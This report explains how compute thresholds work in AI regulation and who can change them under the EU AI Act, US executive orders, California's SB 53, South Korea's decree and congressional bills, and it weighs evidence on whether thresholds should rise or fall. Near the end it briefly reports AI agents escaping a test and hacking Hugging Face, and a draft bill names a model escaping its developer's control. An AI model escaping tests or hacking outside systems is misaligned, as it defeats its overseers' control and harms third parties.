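# Compute reporting rules for AI developers and how their thresholds can be changed without renegotiation

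## What is a compute reporting regime, and what does its threshold trigger?

A compute reporting regime is a set of rules requiring developers of artificial intelligence to tell a public authority how much computing power ("compute") they use or hold. Under most such rules, a developer must notify the authority only if a training run uses more than a set amount of compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. Banking law in the United States uses a threshold in the same way, giving closer supervision to banks with $250 billion or more in assets than to smaller ones.

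The European Union has a compute threshold in force, and the US federal government had one from 2023 until President Trump revoked the order that contained it. Some treaty proposals would apply thresholds internationally, and some would also cap compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable models had grown about fourfold every year since 2010, so a threshold that covered only the largest training runs when lawmakers chose it may cover dozens of ordinary ones a few years later. The design of a reporting regime therefore includes how the threshold can be changed and who has to agree.

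### Counting operations

An AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Each step requires arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and very large or small values. One such operation is called a FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model.

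For language models, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that software splits the text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out afterwards how each parameter should change takes about four more.

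The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) puts its training data at about 15 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15 trillion is roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 36 followed by twenty-four zeros. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the estimate is within about 5 percent. Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that US lawmakers have preferred.

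The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts the same formula for some large language models. Developers may use another method if the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. An error of 30 percent either way would still leave Llama 3's total between 10^25 and 10^26, but it could determine whether the rule applies to a model at 1.1 × 10^25. The formula also needs care with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, counts only the parameters active for each token.

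Rules can also differ on which stages of training count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on general data, because the later stages were comparatively small (usually around 1 percent of pre-training) and many different firms repeat them. The EU also counts later fine-tuning and the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The wider definition now looks safer, because later stages can take up a larger share of compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre with the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages.

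FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. By that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip that peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that rate for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

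Under the Commission's other method of estimating training compute, a developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reach. Suppose a developer has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and gets half of that peak. A run the size of Llama 3's would take about 85 days. With 20,000 chips it would take about 43 days, but the FLOP total would be the same. Thresholds for training runs are therefore set in FLOP, while thresholds for clusters or stocks of chips are set in FLOP/s or number of chips. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 had reporting duties of both kinds.

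The second kind of rule covers deployment capacity, which is the computing power available to run finished models, for customers or inside the developer's own company. One answer from a chatbot takes very little compute compared with a training run. But a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and over time the compute used to run it can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A developer could obey every rule about training runs and still multiply the number of copies of a model at work, which only a rule on capacity would cover.

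### From declaration to consequence

A developer that plans a training run above the EU threshold must first notify the Commission. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires it to do so without delay, and no later than two weeks after it becomes clear that the model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers would typically know this roughly one to three weeks before the main training run begins, because they plan such expensive runs in advance. The researchers propose that the notification include the number and type of chips, the running time, the expected utilisation and the model's basic architecture.

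Those details make checking possible, because they are the inputs to both methods of estimation. If a developer declares 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, but its records show 40 million H100-hours at half of peak speed, one method gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the other about 7.1 × 10^25. Somebody has to explain the gap. (Finding a run that nobody declared is a much harder job.)

The next step is to test the model itself, because a FLOP total reveals little about what a particular model can do. Under the AI Act, the developer must evaluate the model and address any "systemic" risks, roughly those of large-scale harm. The European Commission can also run its own evaluations. What happens next depends on the results. The Commission says its powers include requesting safety measures, recalling the model from the market and, from 2 August 2026, imposing fines of up to 3 percent of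 global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the model turns out to be harmless, the developer may face only the paperwork and testing.

The requirements that a threshold triggers can become stricter over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one possible path. At first, developers only give notice of large runs. Later, they must also submit a risk assessment, and eventually they need a regulator's approval before starting a run, as is already the case for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The FLOP threshold can stay the same throughout, but by the last stage a developer who crosses it without approval is breaking the law.

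### When the number is a limit

A reporting threshold is a number above which a developer must notify or disclose, though crossing it is lawful. A limit is a number that a developer may not exceed, either at all or without permission. If 10^26 FLOP is a reporting threshold, a company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP can start once it files a notice, but if the same number is a limit, the company must get a permit, halve the run or cancel it.

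Some proposals set several thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes one such proposal, the US Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a bill that would have required registration for models trained with less compute and a permit, before training or deployment, for those trained with more. Other proposals add a still higher threshold above which nobody may develop or deploy a model, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety consortium. The EU's 10^25 threshold is a reporting threshold, but it also triggers evaluation, security and incident-reporting duties.

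Changing a limit has more serious consequences than changing a reporting threshold. Lowering a reporting threshold tenfold means that more developers have to file notices and the authority needs more people to read them, but the same change to a limit forces some developers to abandon runs for which they have already bought the chips. A reporting threshold that is too low wastes people's time until somebody raises it. A limit that is too low stops useful work, and one that is too high permits the kind of run its drafters feared, which may be hard to undo. In an agreement between states, a government that accepted a cap of 10^26 has not agreed to 10^25, and it may suspect that a rival gains more from the change.

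Heim and Koessler propose that crude measures should trigger duties that are less definitive and cost less to meet, and that stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

### Why regulators chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute before a training run, and does so anyway to budget for it. Most other measures lawmakers could have chosen are available only later, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous skills, which requires a trained model, or its number of users, which can't be counted before release. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says laws rely on training compute mainly because it is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

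Compute is also easier to measure than a capability such as hacking, even without a single agreed standard for which operations to count. Experts can disagree over which test best captures a model's hacking skill, and two teams may run the same test differently. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an outside checker can look at those records without seeing the model or its data.

Compute roughly tracks both capability and cost. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts text; Erben and colleagues point to the pattern across 231 language models. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. They call their price per chip-hour rather optimistic, and the estimates exclude staff and experiments, but the tenfold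 increase matters more than the exact figures. Because large runs are so expensive, a high threshold mostly exempts universities and small firms.

Compute is much more loosely linked to actual risk, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds should not be used alone and may work best as an easy first filter. That seems right, and it matters more for limits than for reporting. False alarms are acceptable in a first filter because an assessment follows. A flat cap has no later stage where mistakes can be corrected, so capping compute needs a stronger argument than requiring developers to report it.

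### Three ways to change the number

A number in a law or treaty can change through a formula already in the text, a decision by a body with delegated power, or an amendment.

Erben and colleagues suggest, as one possible formula, a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. When somebody trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 without an official decision. The formula depends on trustworthy figures for the largest run, which reports can supply. A threshold that rises with the largest run suits a filter for the most advanced models, but it would defeat the purpose of most limits.

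Alternatively, the law can let a named body reset the number. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law and that can be vetoed by the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit. Raising the figure to 10^26 this way would be an adjustment, meaning a change to a number or list under a power that the law or treaty already contains. A body can weigh evidence that no formula anticipated, but it can also do nothing. Erben and colleagues recommended the move to 10^26 in 2025, and in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to any update, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

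An amendment changes the text of a law or treaty through the procedure set out in that law or treaty. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July and, as the law firm COBALT explains, postponed certain deadlines and added new requirements. The regulation is written as a list of edits. One entry, in the copy among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, begins "in Article 2, the following paragraph is added". Parliament and the Council had to pass the regulation as legislation.

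Amending a treaty often requires ratification. Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, often after approval by its legislature. Suppose two governments sign a treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP and takes effect on ratification. The cap is not in force until each government has taken the treaty to its parliament for a vote and then confirmed its consent. If the two later want to lower the cap to 10^25 FLOP, they may have to repeat this process, with different members in parliament and perhaps less goodwill.

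Under tacit acceptance, a change to a treaty binds every party that does not object by a deadline, so the parties don't have to ratify each change. Suppose a treaty's members adopt a lower cap on 1 January and allow six months for objections. A state that objects by 30 June is not bound by the new cap, which takes effect for all the others on 1 July. Under ordinary ratification, a state that did not respond would not be bound.

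## Who may change the thresholds in today's AI laws?

The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the European Parliament or the Council can veto the change within a few months. California's legislature would have to pass a new statute to change the state's threshold of 10^26, while South Korea's government could change its threshold by decree. The US federal government has had no published compute threshold since January 2025. None of these authorities appears to have changed a threshold that was already in force.

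### What the EU threshold does

Amending the AI Act normally takes the EU's full legislative procedure. The Commission may adapt certain parts without it, according to a Commission FAQ republished by ITM (2025), a media-law institute in Münster. The FAQ's examples are the compute threshold and the list of "high-risk" uses of AI, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The Commission must review the list every year, but the Act sets no such timetable for the threshold.

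*Article 51* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) puts a model in the "systemic risk" class, which carries the heaviest duties, if it has "high impact capabilities", measured with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article's second paragraph presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, unless shown otherwise, if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is therefore presumed to have these capabilities even before anyone tests it.

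The developer must then notify the Commission and include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The developer may also argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires those arguments to be "sufficiently substantiated" and based on the model's specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also add a model that is below the threshold. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It applies criteria from an annex to the law, which include test results, the number of users, scalability and the tools a model can access, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. The developer of a model added this way may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If the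 Commission says no, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

So the Commission already has some control over who bears the duties without changing the threshold. If 10^25 is too low, it can exempt harmless models when their developers argue for it. If 10^25 is too high, it can designate dangerous models individually. But both methods require a separate decision for each model, and Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The exemption is also meant for exceptional cases, so it would be poorly suited to a system in which most developers who notified the Commission had to seek one.

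Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to change the number itself. Under it, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission reads this broadly, saying on its question-and-answer page that it could adjust the value, add thresholds, or both. It might, for example, keep 10^25 for most models and add another threshold for models that specialise in biology.

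Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as developments that could justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient chips make a training run of any given size cheaper and more common, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the most advanced models. The article lets the Commission decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

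### How a delegated act becomes law

To raise the threshold to 10^26, for example, the Commission would first have to consult experts from every member state. After adopting the delegated act, it would have to send it to Parliament and the Council at the same time. Under Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the act takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months, and they can end it early if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

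If the Commission sent the act on 1 February 2027, the new threshold could take effect at the start of May, or at the start of August with an extension. Meta's Llama 3 model would then fall below the threshold and no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, though the Commission could still designate it individually.

The veto is hard to use. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, counting those who don't vote. The Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of governments that object and the populations they represent, so a few unhappy governments can't block a new threshold. Neither Parliament nor the Council can rewrite the threshold. If the Commission proposes 10^26 and Parliament would prefer 5 × 10^25, Parliament has to accept the act or reject it.

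A delegated act may not be much faster than amending the law. The Commission proposed the changes that became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council agreed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. The process took about eight months for a long list of changes that the institutions treated as urgent. A delegated act could need six months after adoption, plus the time for drafting and consultation. It mainly gives the Commission control. Because silence from Parliament and the Council counts as consent, the Commission doesn't have to assemble a majority for its proposed threshold or bargain over unrelated parts of the Act.

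The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the term ends. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, so by about the start of November 2028. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time, but revocation would not undo earlier changes. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 in 2027 and Parliament revoked the power in 2028, the threshold would stay at 10^26 until legislators changed it.

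Article 290 also limits delegated acts to changing non-essential parts of a law. In a 2012 case about border patrols at sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that rules are essential if they require political choices that belong to the legislature. Raising or lowering the 10^25 threshold looks permissible, because legislators expressly gave the Commission that task. Turning the threshold into a cap on training runs would almost certainly need new legislation. A threshold for chip stocks or deployment capacity probably would too, since Article 51 is about the compute used to train a model. The Commission's power would therefore be of little use for limiting how many copies of a model a company can run.

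The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold. Its edits follow the order of the AI Act and skip from Article 50 to Article 56. It replaced parts of Article 97, mainly to add delegated powers on other subjects, and the new text keeps the Commission's power over the threshold, with the same term and veto period. Leaving the threshold unchanged is only weak evidence that legislators liked 10^25, because they may have thought that the Commission could adjust it.

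### Why 10^25 is still there

The Commission has been considering a change since at least the summer of 2025. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. In October, the Commission's research centre listed the study by Erben and colleagues in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Besides recommending 10^26, the study proposed that regulators and expert groups review the threshold regularly.

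In February 2026, the review was on the Commission's list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note that MLex had seen. The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether that meant no action in 2026. Its top priority was a measure on how it would investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that the Commission published a draft of that measure in March and took comments until 9 April.

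By then experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, according to Bertuzzi. The Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act on the threshold by December 2026. Meanwhile, the EU used its slower procedure to postpone other parts of the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators moved the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were late.

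The most likely explanation is that the Commission has no deadline. LexisNexis notes that the Commission can choose when to adopt such a measure if the law doesn't set a date. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to act "when necessary", but the Commission is also the first to judge whether a change is necessary.

When a law sets a deadline, other institutions can go to court to enforce it. The EU's 2012 law on biocides, which are products such as disinfectants and rat poison, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. A government that wanted a new compute threshold could also sue, but it would first have to persuade the court that an update was necessary, and courts tend to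 leave such technical judgements to the Commission.

One argument for waiting to change a threshold is that developers plan large runs well in advance. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how adaptability fits with legal predictability. If a company trains a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, hires people to handle the extra duties, and then sees the threshold rise to 10^26 three months later, it has wasted some of the money it spent on hiring. Lowering the threshold would be worse, because it could impose duties on companies that had planned around the old number. Keeping an old number without saying when it might change is not very predictable either. These are reasons to give notice of changes, which a regular schedule of the sort Erben and colleagues propose would do.

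### Executive Order 14110 and what replaced it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave the Department of Commerce more freedom than the AI Act gives the Commission. The order told the department to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions under which companies would have to report models and computing clusters. Until it did so, companies had to use the numbers in the order:

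- 10^26 operations for AI models in general;
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of machines in one data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

At the peak speed given earlier, about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the cluster threshold. Running at half that speed, they would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The cluster rule therefore let the government see which companies could cross the main model threshold within a month, whether or not they had announced a run. It also covered clusters used mostly to serve customers, if the machines could train models at the rate set by the cluster threshold.

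In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report their activities and plans every quarter. The bureau kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but it raised the network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. This small change would have spared some companies with slower networks from reporting. The process was supposed to let the agency adjust part of a definition in this way without a new order from the president.

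The bureau never completed the rule. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which also ended its thresholds. The department could easily update the thresholds, but they depended on an order that the next president could revoke alone. The AI Act's threshold is harder to update, and no single official can abolish it.

Trump has since set up a different kind of review through Executive Order 14409, which he issued in June 2026. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a group led by the National Security Agency is to design a process that gives the government access to new AI models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is formally voluntary. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret, so developers have no published threshold to compare their models with.

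A secret test is about as easy to change as a rule can be. Officials could decide that a certain level of hacking skill calls for a review, and developers might get no warning. De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that some details of the tests should be classified, but she argues that a developer should be able to predict whether its model faces review before a training run ends. She points to export controls, where the government has for decades published thresholds such as encryption key length while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants a public screen for AI too, with authority to update it as the technology changes.

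Her proposal seems sensible for a reporting rule, and the case for it is even stronger for a limit, because a company can't plan to stay below a limit unless it can find out what the limit is.

### The American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises its two tests. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

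All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and normally send the office a summary of their risk assessments every three months. Breaking these rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

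By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions, including the definition of a frontier model, which contains the threshold. Even if it recommends 10^27, the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it. The yearly deadline ensures that the threshold is reviewed regularly, which the AI Act doesn't guarantee, but legislators can ignore the department's advice indefinitely.

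SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also started with a threshold of 10^26 but would have let a state agency set it from 2027 onwards. SB 53 leaves that decision to the legislature.

California's revenue test may make an outdated compute threshold less of a problem. Suppose runs of 10^26 operations become ordinary and a company with revenue of $20 million completes one. It becomes a frontier developer and has to report incidents, but it does not have to submit quarterly risk summaries. If its revenue reaches $600 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2029 without a change in the law. The EU's presumption has no revenue test, so a compute threshold that is too low subjects small developers to all the duties for systemic-risk models.

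Revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded start-up may have a very capable model and almost no sales. In California, such a start-up would face only the lighter duties.

New York's legislators have already changed a test of this kind once. The RAISE Act, as they passed it in June 2025, combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after they agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and replaced the computing cost test with a $500 million revenue test. The change came before the law took effect, so no company had to adjust to a new rule halfway through a training run. A later change would affect companies that already report under the test, and those companies would have more reason to lobby.

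### The bills in Congress

Several competing federal proposals would replace or supplement the state laws. According to De Mooy, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 uses 10^26, the same threshold as the revoked executive order. It would add independent audits and security tests for the most advanced systems. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also uses 10^26. Exceeding the threshold would have a much heavier consequence under this bill, because a developer would have to join a federal testing programme before releasing its system. Any later change to the threshold would therefore change which companies could release a product without taking part.

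The AI company Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces to a policy framework the company published in June. The framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test misses, but it could become outdated as research budgets grow.

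Anthropic's draft uses separate criteria for who must report and what the government may forbid. Companies above a certain size would have to test and report. To block a model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable risk of disaster in the near future, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Congress could therefore raise or lower the size thresholds without changing what the government can ban.

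Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That bill was introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026.

For the states, the most important part of these bills may be how they affect state law. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed it, parts of California's SB 53 could stop applying without any action by the state's legislature. The company had said in June that states should keep their full authority as long as there was no strong federal law.

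### South Korea's decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves its training compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP. Developers whose systems exceed the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and monitor safety incidents.

South Korea's government can change the threshold by amending the decree. The State Council, the country's cabinet, deliberates on the new text and the president signs it. The National Assembly doesn't vote on the amendment, and it has no fixed period for objections like the one in the EU's AI Act. If its members dislike the new threshold, they have to change the statute.

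This is probably the simplest way to keep a reporting threshold current, and a mistake would be fairly easy to correct. Setting a cap on compute this way would be riskier, because a government could raise the cap by decree just before a favoured company's next training run. The legislature might have no chance to respond until the run was over. The EU's veto period would at least give Parliament and the Council three months to notice the change and object.

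| Instrument | Number | Who may change it | By what step | Changed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Delegated act, with three to six months for a veto by Parliament or the Council | No sign of a proposal by December 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological-sequence models; 10^20 per second for clusters | Department of Commerce | Agency rule | The department proposed a change to the cluster definition in 2024, but Trump revoked the order before the rule was final |
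| US Executive Order 14409 | None published | Executive branch | Unpublished decision | Not public |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | State legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | New statute | No known change |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | President and State Council | Amended decree | No known change |

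## What evidence shows that a compute threshold should move?

The growing number of large training runs is a reason to raise a compute threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Which matters more depends on the rule's purpose. If a regulator wants to examine whichever models are the most advanced, the threshold should rise with the largest runs. If it wants to know about every model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because training a model with that skill takes less compute each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, draws a similar distinction for compute limits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A limit can be set to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models, or only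 to stop them from reaching some unacceptable capability. MIRI hopes that the unacceptable level is higher than today's best, but doesn't know how much higher.

### More runs cross a fixed number

Suppose ten developers each train one large model a year. The largest run uses 10^26 FLOP, and each of the others uses half as much as the one above it. Four of the ten exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If every developer then quadruples its compute each year, the growth rate Heim and Koessler reported for notable models, six exceed the threshold after one year, eight after two, and all ten after three. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would catch four models every year.

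Real developers don't grow in step like this, but chip sales suggest the same trend. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Bertuzzi's report that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 is also consistent with this trend.

Notices burden a regulator mostly by taking up staff time. If its staff can study four models closely in a year and thirty developers file notices, either each model gets less than a seventh of the time that close study takes, or most of the files go unread. This is a good reason to raise a threshold of 10^25 but a much weaker reason to raise one of 10^26, because some of the most capable models now seem to fall below 10^26.

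### Anthropic's models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Some had needed far less, and some of the models below 10^26 advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed the same thing that day, the site reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

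McCandlish concluded that compute tracks AI progress less closely than people had expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He warned that a rule relying only on a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models.

This is a company's account of its own models, without a total for each one. It is also flattering, since McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. But he used it to argue for a threshold that he said might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which is some reason to believe him.

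The statement fits what the company said earlier. In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added in his note, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, that future models would be much bigger.

Outsiders also expected bigger models. *my picture of the present in ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate of about 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026. The commenter assumed that 200,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations per second, ran for three months at 40 percent of that peak, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. McCandlish said "most" models, so both accounts could be right if Mythos is an exception.

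The estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second as it does in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic. California's threshold counts operations regardless of precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit could roughly double its total without using more chips or running them for longer.

In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. McCandlish also said that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on 10^26 alone. That claim is harder to accept, because the state may not have meant the compute threshold when it said, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. According to National Law Review's summary, the law counts a loss of control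 as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. If the hack did not qualify because no one was hurt, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have made no difference.

So the EU may have too many models above its threshold, while California may have too few. Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, and Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower theirs to 10^25, which would nearly swap the two numbers. The recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's applies only to large developers, whereas the EU's presumption covers companies of any size.

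### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

If a capability needs C FLOP today, and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs:

C ÷ r^t

For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
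| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |

At Heim and Koessler's estimated price, the training run would cost about $70 million today. Two years later it would cost about $8 million at the 3x rate and about $270,000 at the 16x rate, even if chips got no cheaper. Many university departments could afford $270,000.

The 3x rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which MIRI uses for its own thresholds. The researchers collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much compute a model needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text. That amount halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 per year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

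The estimate covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023, according to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on the same forum by a researcher who co-wrote a related paper. It leaves out several later advances, such as the large-scale use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards. MIRI believes that more recent data show a much faster trend, but its post gives no figure.

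The 6x and 16x rows are therefore scenarios that no comparably reliable measurement supports. A rate of 6x is slightly above the top of Ho's range and seems quite possible. A rate of 16x would make a threshold ten times too high within ten months, so a regulator should want strong evidence before acting on it.

The compute needed for hacking could fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed to predict text, so even a precise rate for text prediction might be wrong for hacking or biology. MIRI points out that a model's error at predicting text means little until somebody connects it to real-world abilities, and that tests of those abilities have their own problems.

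A threshold that tracks the largest training runs can quickly diverge from one that tracks a fixed capability. If both start at 10^26, the largest runs grow fourfold a year, and efficiency improves threefold a year, then after two years the first threshold would be 1.6 × 10^27 and the second 1.1 × 10^25, a 144-fold difference. A compromise at their geometric mean would be about 1.3 × 10^26, close to the original number, and would serve neither aim very well.

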